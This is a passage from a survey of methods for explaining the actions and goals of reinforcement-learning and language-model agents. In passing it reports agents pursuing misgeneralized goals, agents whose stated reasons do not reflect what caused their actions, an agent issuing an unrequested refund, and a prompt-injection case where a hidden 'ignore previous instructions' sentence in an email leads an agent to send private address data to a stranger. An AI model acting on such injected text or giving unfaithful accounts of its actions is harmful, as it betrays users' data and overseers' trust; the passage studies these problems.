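The default rule settles the choice between tea and cola, and the robot brings tea. The robot's explanation is contrastive, accurate and, if it followed the rule, faithful. But all the reasons in the explanation concern the trip to the kitchen. Someone who asks "Why tea rather than cola?" may want to know why the robot thought they would prefer tea, and the robot never considered which drink they would prefer.

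## What can an agent trained by reward say about its goals and its actions?

The drinks robot compared its plans by cost because its program told it to. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns what to do by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward that it receives after each action. A designer writes the rule that produces this number, for example +10 for each clean cell and −1 for each minute. Training gives the agent a policy, the rule by which it maps each situation, or state, to an action. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy:

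Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent with good estimates of Q can take the action with the highest estimate.

The agent can answer "Why did you mop rather than sweep?" by saying that Q was higher for mopping. This answer is contrastive but nearly useless to the owner, because each Q-value combines all the rewards expected from that moment on into one number.

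### Why "which goal?" has no ready answer

Many researchers treat the reward itself as the goal. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing expected total reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (1999) notes that a designer can express both "land this airplane" and "don't crash into any other airplanes" through rewards.

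In both cases, though, the designer chose the goal before training began. A robot trained by reward that drives to the workshop only chooses one movement after another. Nothing in its policy has to correspond to the goal of being repaired, whereas a BDI robot can log the step at which it commits to repair. So "Why repair rather than clean?" becomes two questions, one for the designer, who decided how much reward each outcome earns, and one about the robot's actions, such as why it turned towards the workshop.

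The 2022 review *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* notes that understanding why an agent did something dangerous may require knowing that it prefers speed over safety. The main methods all start from actions, but the review suggests that contrastive methods could be extended to goals.

### Comparing what would happen next

One way to unpack an action-value is to list the events behind it, as van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) did in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. In their example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The program answers in four steps:

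1. It builds a foil policy by adding a bonus to the moves the user named: Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a), where Q_t is the learned action-value and Q_I the bonus. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy.
2. It simulates both policies for a number of steps, using a model of how actions change the world.
3. It translates the results into terms a user knows, such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap".
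4. It subtracts one list from the other: Path(π_t) − Path(π_f), where π_t is the learned policy and π_f the foil.

Like a planner that replans with a constraint, this program works out what would have happened under the foil. It then subtracts the foil's outcomes from those of the agent's own route, so the answer leaves out outcomes unique to the foil. If the foil leads to the monster, the answer can include the agent's route reaching the goal but not the foil's route reaching the monster. Van der Waa and colleagues also describe a fuller version that lists the outcomes unique to each route.

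Their formula for the bonus has a flaw. The foil policy will choose the user's move only if the bonus exceeds the gap between the two action-values, but the formula uses the immediate reward of the user's move minus that of the agent's move. This difference is zero when both moves have the same reward, as most moves on the grid do, and negative when the user's move has a lower one. In either case the foil policy may not follow the user's suggestion.

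In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations. Most participants preferred explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. The researchers point out that the best single move on the simple grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial.

Later methods also use future events to explain actions. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), the agent learns a map of the states it expects to visit after each action. In a taxi task, two actions had equal action-values but led to different routes, a difference that does not appear in the values alone. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) explains actions by their expected outcomes, because a single value does not show when each outcome occurs.

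### Splitting the reward into terms

Designers often build a reward by adding up several terms. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) has the agent learn a separate action-value for each term *c*, so that Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a). The contrast between two actions is then a list of differences, one for each term:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

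Suppose that a cleaning robot meets a person in a narrow corridor and can either wait or squeeze past. Its designer rewarded clean floors and penalized both contact with people and time spent. The robot has learned these action-values:

| Reward term | Wait | Squeeze past | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Safety | −1 | −8 | +7 |
| Speed | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | +3 |

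The robot waits. The cleaning term drops out of the explanation because it is the same for both actions, as Lipton's difference condition requires. If there are many terms, the program shortens the list. It adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action (here 4) and finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them (here safety, at 7). It then includes just enough disadvantages to show why all of those advantages were needed. The resulting explanation is that the robot waited because waiting is safer, although it is slower.

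Which goal the robot seems to rank higher depends on the situation and on the time penalty the designer chose. Here, it seems to have safety as a goal and to rank it above speed. If the person steps back, so that squeezing past now scores −3 on safety, the safety difference shrinks to 2 while the speed difference stays at −4. The robot then squeezes past and seems to rank speed above safety, although neither its policy nor its reward has changed. If the designer had made the time penalty twice as large and the robot's later behavior stayed the same, the speed difference would be −8, and the robot would have squeezed past even before the person stepped back.

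Even the word "safety" is the designer's label, perhaps for a penalty triggered by a switch in the bumper. If the designer had called this reward term "bumper signals", the explanation based on the same numbers would be that waiting leads to fewer bumper signals, which would not look like a statement of the robot's goals.

The differences are also misleading if the agent learns the terms separately. HRA, an earlier method, computes each term's action-value as if the agent would act for that term alone from the next step on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it on a small grid with gold and treasure. One step below the treasure, the agent kept moving into a wall. Its values for moves that did not end the game included gold that it never collected, so an explanation would have cited the gold. Their method updates every term as if the agent would next take the action with the highest total. They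 proved that each term's value converges to the correct one when the values are stored in a table.

They also applied the method to Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it. The game's designers had added shaping rewards, which guide learning by rewarding things like moving slowly or getting closer to the landing pad. Near the pad, these rewards accounted for almost the whole difference between firing the main engine and doing nothing, and the crash penalty hardly mattered. They concluded that shaping dominated the policy. But the agent may have been going to land safely after either action, in which case the crash penalty would not affect the comparison, however large it was. Comparing two actions shows only how they differ, which may not reflect what the policy as a whole achieves.

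*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* later extended the technique to actor-critic methods, a widely used family in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates their value. The paper uses the separate terms mainly to help designers find out why training went wrong.

### Following causes to the reward

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adapts Miller's structural model, which opened this line of work, to learned policies. It explains an action by the chain of causes that leads from the action to the reward. Its main example is an agent that plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and armies. A person first draws a graph of causes and effects, in which supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army, and the size of the army affects how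 many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. During training, the program fits an equation to each link.

To explain an action, the program follows the chain from that action to the reward and keeps only the first and last links. To explain why the agent did not take another action, the program also works out the conditions that would have made that action best, and compares the two chains.

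Suppose the user asks why the agent built supply depots rather than barracks. The agent had one depot, and the program calculates that barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had had three. The program prints that building depots is more desirable, in order to have more depots, "as the goal is to have" more destroyed units and buildings.

The number of depots does differ between the two actions, but the printed answer omits the figure of three. It gives the goal instead, which building barracks would also have served. Madumal and colleagues always include the end of the chain, which is the goal, because psychologists have found that people value goals in explanations. But under Lipton's condition, a goal that both actions serve cannot explain the choice between them.

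The equations also describe the game rather than the policy. As a check, the researchers used them to predict the agent's next action. The best predictions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 74% in a taxi task and 57% for a simulated two-legged walker. Where the predictions fail, the chain may describe the game correctly without explaining why the agent acted.

Madumal and colleagues also tested the explanations on 120 people, who watched clips of the StarCraft II agent and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. People given causal explanations scored an average of 10.9 out of 16, compared with 8.5 for those given no explanation. The difference was significant but modest, since anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

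*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a later method that learns the causal graph from data, though someone still has to define the variables first.

### Showing the world the agent expected

Lipton warned that reasoning backwards from a different outcome is vague. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to reason this way. Their agent already learns a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They add a reverse model that predicts the previous state. The user names the action the agent should have taken. The world model predicts where that action would have led, and the reverse model then generates a picture of how the world should have looked beforehand.

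They tested this with 70 people and a modified version of Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent had to make coffee from odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers changed something in the world, and the agent failed or became inefficient. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, which gave them a 1-in-16 chance of guessing correctly. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the generated pictures.

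| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The pictures clearly helped, and participants who saw them took no longer on average. However, Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single unchanging world so that any change would confuse it. The generated pictures therefore mostly showed that familiar world, and participants could find the cause by comparing two images. An agent trained in many worlds would have no single picture of what it expected. The procedure also assumes that the agent would have taken the user's action in the generated state, without running the policy there to check. This assumption is fairly safe in an unchanging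 world but may fail elsewhere.

### Counterfactual states for a bike-sharing system

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compare four ways to find a state in which an agent would have acted differently. Their agent moves bikes among five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing system. Its reward is −100 for each missing bike and −0.01 for each bike moved. They chose 100 states in which the best action was much better than the worst.

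| Method | How it finds a state | Time per answer | Plausible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Generates one with a neural network | under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | Searches a tree of future actions | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | Evolves sequences of future actions | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | Evolves alternative past actions | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

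Each method found an answer in 99% of cases. The neural network was by far the fastest, but it took more than half a day to train. Some of the states it produced were also impossible, such as stations holding more bikes than they had room for.

The last column is more discouraging, because even the method that changed the fewest features changed about 12 of the 38 in a state. An operator would have to work out which of these changed the agent's action. The study also did not fix a foil. Any state in which the agent did something else counted as an answer, so the operator could not ask why the agent sent bikes to one station rather than another. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the answers on users.

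### Several robots with separate policies

Explanation is harder when several agents each have their own policy and see only what is nearby. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) considers robots that rescue people and fight fires together. Their program records which tasks had to come before others in many simulated runs, and uses this record to answer questions about when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next.

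To answer a "why not" question, the program compares the situation the user asks about with situations in which the robots completed the task, and finds the smallest set of missing conditions. If a user asks why robots 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is done, the answer might be that task B "may" need to be completed. The program uses "may" when the records don't show which task came first.

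In a study, 21 participants answered significantly more questions correctly with these explanations than with ones made separately for each robot and then merged. The improvement was large for all three types of question.

However, the program's conditions come from what the robots did, not from how their policies work. If B happened before C in every run only because B was closer, the program could still report B as a requirement for C. The approach is also limited when robots work largely independently. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

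### Do subgoals make goal selection explainable?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning seems to restore the missing step of goal selection. As *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes it, a high-level policy chooses a subgoal *g*, which represents a state to reach, and a low-level policy chooses the actions. The low-level policy earns more reward the closer it gets:

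r = −‖φ(s′) − g‖²

Here s′ is the next state, and φ condenses it into a short list of numbers. A log of such an agent would show which subgoal it was pursuing at any moment.

In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) explain an agent's actions by combining its current subgoal with differences in decomposed reward, because the same action can be part of several courses of behavior. The robot's owner could then learn that the robot turned left on its way to the workshop and that turning left was quicker.

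It does not explain why the robot was on its way to the workshop. The high-level policy is also trained by reward, and its actions are choices of subgoal. The answer to "Why this subgoal rather than that one?" is therefore again that the chosen one had a higher action-value. A subgoal may also be a list of numbers that a person can't interpret, although *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers several systems that describe their subgoals in ordinary language.

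An intermediate layer also does not necessarily control what the agent does. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) adds a "behavior mode" between a robot's sensors and its actions to make the policy easier to explain. But the part of the policy that chooses actions also receives condensed sensor data, so it could learn to choose actions without using the mode. An explanation that cites the mode is faithful only if changing the mode would change the action.

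Contrastive explanations of subgoal choice are rare, and there seems to be no established method for agents trained purely by reward. The closest example is Stein's (2021) *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, whose robot is a planner with learned estimates. It looks for a destination in a building it has only partly seen, and each subgoal is an opening into unexplored space. The expected cost of trying an opening is

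Q = D + P·S + (1 − P)(E + Q′)

where D is the distance to the opening, P the probability that it leads to the destination, S the remaining distance if it does, E the cost of exploring it if it does not, and Q′ the expected cost of then trying the best opening left. A neural network estimates P, S and E from camera images.

If a user asks why the robot chose one opening over another, the program adjusts the network in small steps until the robot would choose the other opening. It then reports how the most important estimates changed. For instance, the robot might have chosen the right-hand opening if the estimated probability of reaching the destination had been higher through that opening and lower through the left-hand one.

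Stein tested whether these changes alter the robot's behavior. He took the 50 simulated runs where the robot did worst compared with a simple planner, and in each run applied the changes from one explanation that used four estimates. The average distance fell from 124 to 94, and the intervention succeeded in 37 of the 50 runs. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible-sounding explanation alone, although adjusting the network also shifts estimates that the explanation leaves out. Stein also warns that the robot may perform better with exaggerated probabilities, in which case a stated probability of 80% would not mean what a user thinks. He did not test the explanations on people.

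### When the learned goal differs from the rewarded one

Explanations based on reward assume that the agent learned to seek what the designer rewarded, which is not always true. In a well-known 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and his co-authors trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

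The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, so an explanation that infers the agent's goal from the reward would be that it ran right to get the coin. This would have been wrong even in training, although the agent's behavior there would not have revealed the mistake. Splitting the reward into terms would not help, because the agent could have learned to expect the "coin" term from reaching the end of the level. Simulating the consequences of the agent's actions would do better, because the simulated path would run past the coin, but it would only show where the agent was going, not what made it go there.

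Singh and colleagues' coffee-making agents had a related problem. Removing an object that the recipe did not need disrupted one of them, so its policy depended on something that played no part in the rewarded task. (The Lunar Lander result is different, because the shaping terms were part of the reward.)

In a 2023 follow-up, Ulisse Mini and co-authors looked for the goal inside the network of an agent that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When tested, the agent headed for the cheese in some situations and for the corner in others. The researchers identified eleven channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese, and by altering them they could partly control where the agent went. For this agent, "Why the corner rather than the cheese?" is a real question about goal selection, but we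 have to look for the answer in the network, because the reward was for the cheese in both cases.

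## Do the reasons a language-model agent gives explain what it aimed at and what it did?

Researchers had to alter the maze agent's network to find out why it ran to the corner, because they could not ask it. People can ask an agent built on a large language model why it did something, but its answer will be fluent whether or not it is true.

A language model is a network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent program runs such a model in a loop:

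1. The program assembles a text called the context. This starts with instructions, which give the agent's role and goal, list its tools and show the format for using them. The user's request follows.
2. The model continues the text. Many models first write out some reasoning.
3. The model then writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs.
4. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and returns to the second step.

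Suppose the manager of the cleaning robot's building asks a language-model agent to find a time for mopping the corridor. The agent could check the booking calendar or email the tenants, and it checks the calendar. The manager asks, "Why did you check the calendar rather than email the tenants?" The agent replies that checking the calendar gives an answer at once and disturbs nobody.

This reply is contrastive and sensible. But the program obtained it by adding the manager's question to the context and letting the model continue the text, and no step in that procedure looks up what caused the tool call. Perhaps the model chose the calendar because it came first in the list of tools. If the agent had emailed the tenants, it could have explained just as smoothly that tenants know their plans better than a calendar does. (In the tool for planning a family's afternoon, a language model only put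 computed answers into words. Here it has to supply the answer as well.)

Goal selection leaves even less of a record. A BDI agent can log the cycle in which it commits to a goal, but a language-model agent usually gets its main goal from its instructions, and its subgoals are recorded only if its reasoning text mentions them.

### Reasons to doubt the agent's own account

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to question whether self-explanations are faithful. First, a model has no access to the process that produced its output, and it generates an explanation the same way as any other text. Second, asking for an explanation can change the decision. Third, models tend to agree with their users and can produce coherent reasons even for wrong answers.

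The second reason applies to agents that must give a reason with every action, but not to the manager's question, which came after the tool call.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that the usual tests, which change part of the input and check whether the output changes, are poorly suited to language models. A model can give different outputs for the same input, a missing comma can alter its answer, and it may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one is deleted. These are good reasons to repeat each test many times and to try harmless edits for comparison, but not to abandon the tests. As Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out, if deleting a word that an explanation cites doesn't change the output, this counts against the explanation.

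The claim that models lack access to their own decisions has to face some awkward evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features. They made each prediction with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

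(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80% closes a third of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations closed between 11% and 37% of this gap. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

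Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. But it could happen without the models observing their own computations, because an explanation and a decision from the same network may reflect the same tendencies.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle applied equally to both cases, so by Lipton's difference condition it cannot explain why the model treated them differently.

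### A tool that does nothing

The heart-disease questions involve no tools or sequence of actions. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested agents as they worked on tasks, but asked about their state rather than their reasons. He reasoned that a faithful report should stay the same if the wording around a task changes but the situation does not.

In one experiment, four leading models of late 2025 had an impossible task: they had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each tool call, the agent had to rate how unpleasant its current state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In half of the 80 main runs, it also had a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and restoring a neutral state. In the other half, it had a tool for checking the system's status. Neither tool affected the task.

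Szeider compared the rating that accompanied each use of the extra tool with the rating at the next call.

| Model | Change after the "reset" tool | Change after the status check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The rating should fall somewhat after any extra tool is used, because the earlier rating will often follow a rejection and the later one will not. Comparing with the status check accounts for this, but there is little data for two of the models, since Opus used the status check only 10 times and Gemini 11 times. The difference between the tools was not statistically significant for GPT-5.1, but it was when all four models were pooled.

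Further runs showed that the tool's description mattered most. When the tool had the soothing description but gave a neutral response, the ratings fell about as much as before. Szeider then told the agents to rate only their progress and to treat talk of strain as cosmetic. Gemini and Grok still reported relief. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to support a conclusion.

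The ratings may be unfaithful, or the description may have changed something inside the model, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and the ratings correctly reflected that change. Szeider does not decide between these explanations. Under either one, a falling rating is not evidence that the task is going better.

The test does not carry over directly to reasons for actions. A tool's description does not affect whether a submission succeeds, but it can cause an agent to choose the tool. Grok, for example, made 32% of its calls to the reset tool, compared with 10% to the status check. If it had explained a call by citing the relief promised in the tool's description, that explanation might well have been faithful.

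### When the reasoning causes the action

Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts has an advantage over an explanation it gives afterwards, because the reasoning is in the context when the model chooses. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that such reasoning can affect the choice.

The agent is gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. It moves through a grid of text characters, where it has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal square. At each step it writes its reasoning, then outputs one of four moves. The researchers can cut the reasoning off at any point and force a move to measure the probability of each move at that point.

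One experiment combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model favored the move that the reasoning had originally led to, giving it an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move originally made in response to the prompt.

This held even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning. The model usually does not mention a candidate move until 30% of the way through its reasoning, and most of its early sentences describe the grid. So a description of the wrong surroundings seems to be enough to redirect the agent, even when there is no stated conclusion to copy.

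In a second experiment, they inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The table shows how often the model switched to that choice.

| Probability of the model's eventual move before the insertion | Switched |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. This experiment is weaker evidence about reasons, because the inserted sentence gives the model a conclusion without any grounds for it.

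The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the researchers could find the sentence announcing the move, the preference had settled before that sentence, typically by more than 500 tokens. A reason that appears only late in the text may therefore justify a move the model had already settled on, although inserting a sentence can often still change the move.

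*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a more precise test. The model works out an intermediate result and has to pass it to a tool. The researchers replace the result and check whether the tool call contains the replacement. Models respond to such edits, but how much depends on whether the edit corrects or introduces an error, and on whether the model can reach the answer another way from the original input. The manager should therefore trust the agent's reasoning about the calendar more than its later reply, but only after checking that changing the reasoning would have changed the tool call.

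### Tracing an action to earlier events

Another approach ignores what the agent says about itself. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out which earlier events in an agent's record made its action likely. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The cause is a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

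The method has two stages. It first replays the record one event at a time. After each event, it calculates the probability that the model would now produce the action *a* that it eventually took. The gain from event *i* is

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

where C₁ to Cᵢ are the events so far, such as messages, tool results, memories and the agent's own thoughts. In the second stage, it takes the events with the largest gains and scores each sentence in them by adding two quantities:

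- Drop = log p(a | everything up to this event) − log p(a | the same without the sentence)
- Hold = log p(a | the sentence alone) − log p(a | everything up to this event)

The first quantity measures how necessary the sentence is, and the second measures how sufficient it is. Adding them cancels the term for the full context, so the score is the log-probability of the action given only the sentence, minus its log-probability given the rest of the context.

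Qian and colleagues built eight records with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the top sentence was about the $800 the laptop had helped to earn. In another, an agent asked to read an email sends private address data to a stranger. The method picks out a hidden sentence in the email that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. This comes close to explaining a change of goal, because the sentence replaced the user's task.

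To check the scores, five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The top-scoring sentence was among them 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the simpler method of removing one sentence at a time. But the annotators could not see what caused the action, so these figures measure agreement with what people find plausible, on a very small set of cases. The Drop score is better evidence of a cause because it comes from removing the sentence and running the model again.

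The gains also depend on the order of events. If the agent writes "I will issue a refund" just before issuing one, that thought will probably have a large gain, even though it only passes on the memory's influence.

The method has no foil. It explains why a refund became likely, but not why the agent issued a refund rather than sending an update. One could add a foil by calculating the gains for both actions and subtracting. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

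| Event | Gain for refund | Gain for update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks about the delayed parcel | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| The agent recalls praise for refunds | 3.0 | 0.5 | +2.5 |

Both events made the refund more likely, but only the memory favoured it over the update.

### The difference between calling a tool and replying

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds the foil into its experiment by studying one choice, whether a model calls a tool or answers directly. In the models studied, a tool call begins with a special token, so the first output token shows which option the model chose.

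They look for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. For their main model, Qwen3-8B, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one verb. One asks the model to "write" a piece of code, for example, and the other to "discuss" it. The instructions, the tool and the coding task are identical.
2. Keep the pair if the model calls the tool for the first prompt and answers directly for the second. This gave 500 pairs, of which 300 served to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.
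3. Copy activations from the first run into the second, one place at a time, to find where the decision lies. At layer 24, copying the activations for the last token of the prompt made the model call the tool in every test pair.
4. Average the difference between the two runs at that place over the 300 pairs. The result is a list of numbers that the researchers call the tool-call vector.

The two prompts are designed to differ only in their verb, and one produced a tool call while the other produced a direct answer. Lipton's account works best when there are two actual cases like these to compare. Since the rest of the input is the same, only the verb can explain the difference in output. The subtraction in the fourth step likewise removes what the activations for the two prompts have in common.

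A difference in activations could still be a by-product of the decision. To rule this out, Gong and colleagues added the vector to runs where the model had answered directly and subtracted it from runs where the model had called the tool.

| Setting | Direct answers that became calls | Calls that became direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts kept for testing | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
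| Long telecom support conversations | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests without a verb that asks for action | not tested | 93.1% |

The second row uses a vector rescaled for each kind of tool. The support conversations are the hardest test, with thousands of tokens of history and 16 to 43 tools. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions there, so the effect is real. But the model still made most calls after the subtraction, so other parts of the network must also support them. Six other models have similar vectors, although the one in Granite-3.3-8B stopped only 35.5% of calls on requests without an action verb.

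They also traced how the vector arises. The verb "write" does little to trigger a tool call, since the instructions already make one likely. With a neutral verb, the average probability of a call was 0.85. Verbs like "discuss" activate features of the network that suppress the call, and the probability falls to 0.004. When the researchers switched off five such features, out of more than 650,000, the model called the tool for a quarter of the "discuss" prompts.

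A language-model agent often calls a tool rather than replying because nothing stopped it from making the call. If the agent says it needed the tool, it is citing a need to explain what was mostly default behavior.

The vector alone would make a poor explanation for a user, because it comes close to restating that the model was about to call a tool. The verb and the suppressing features are more informative. The method also covers only the choice between calling a tool and not calling one. It cannot explain why the agent checked the calendar rather than emailed the tenants, since both are tool calls. Explaining that choice would require pairs of prompts that switch the model from one tool to the other.

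### Looking for the goal

An action alone does not show which goal it serves, and the agent's stated goal is open to the same doubts as its other explanations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both the moves and the activations of gpt-oss-20b as it navigates grids towards a goal square.

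They give two reasons why behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's goal. An agent may have the goal but fail because it lacks the ability, and an agent with a different goal may behave exactly as its overseers want while that is useful to it. An agent may also pursue its goal sensibly but with a mistaken picture of the grid, so that its moves look aimless to an observer.

When a locked door blocked the way, the agent that Arghal and colleagues tested always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few inefficient moves were towards the key. If they had tested only grids with doors, they could not have distinguished an agent that collects the key only to open the door from one that also tends to move towards keys it does not need. They suspect that the model learned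 to associate keys with progress, perhaps from text about games, but they did not test this.

Small networks called probes were trained to predict facts about the agent's situation from its activations. One probe predicted the contents of each grid cell and was right for roughly 70% of them. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions. Another probe predicted the agent's coming moves. From activations at the end of the reasoning, it got the next move right 66% of the time. From activations before the reasoning, it got the next five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing.

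The researchers then checked the agent's moves against the map that the probe had recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were inefficient on the real grid were efficient on the recovered map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. But overall, more of the agent's moves were efficient on the real grid (about 87%) than on the recovered map (82.5%), so the recovered map is at best a rough version of whatever the agent used. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as efficient.

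The probe shows that the agent represents where the goal square is, but an agent told to stay away from that square would have to represent its position too. The evidence that the agent wants to reach the square therefore has to include its movement towards it, which brings back the uncertainty about behaviour.

These results also do not concern goal selection, because the prompt gave the agent its only goal. The agent's attraction to the useless key is the closest thing to a choice between goals, but nobody probed the network to find what caused it.

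### When beliefs and actions come apart

Okcu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the previous study, tried to separate three things an explanation might cite: what the agent believed, what it valued and which action it preferred. They measured each differently.

- For beliefs, they trained probes to predict the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left.
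- For values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would make those choices likely. It gave each state a value, based on 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.
- For preferences, they forced a move at many points in the reasoning, as in the experiments with transplanted text.

The belief-action gap is the value that the agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs. Suppose it believes there is an 80% chance that the door is to its right and a 20% chance that the door is to its left, and that moving towards the door is worth 1 and moving away is worth 0. Going right has an expected value of 0.8 and going left has 0.2, so if the agent goes left, the gap is 0.6. Knowing for certain where the door is would raise the expected value of the best action from 0.8 to 1, so that knowledge is worth 0.2.

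| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves matched its measured beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less precise. For example, the probe's accuracy in identifying the agent's exact position fell from 35% to 13% on states not seen in training.

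These gaps depend on a weak model of the agent's values. On new states, the model correctly predicted only 29% of the moves the agent made without reasoning and 45% of those it made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. A large gap may therefore mean that the agent acted against its values, or that the researchers had the values wrong.

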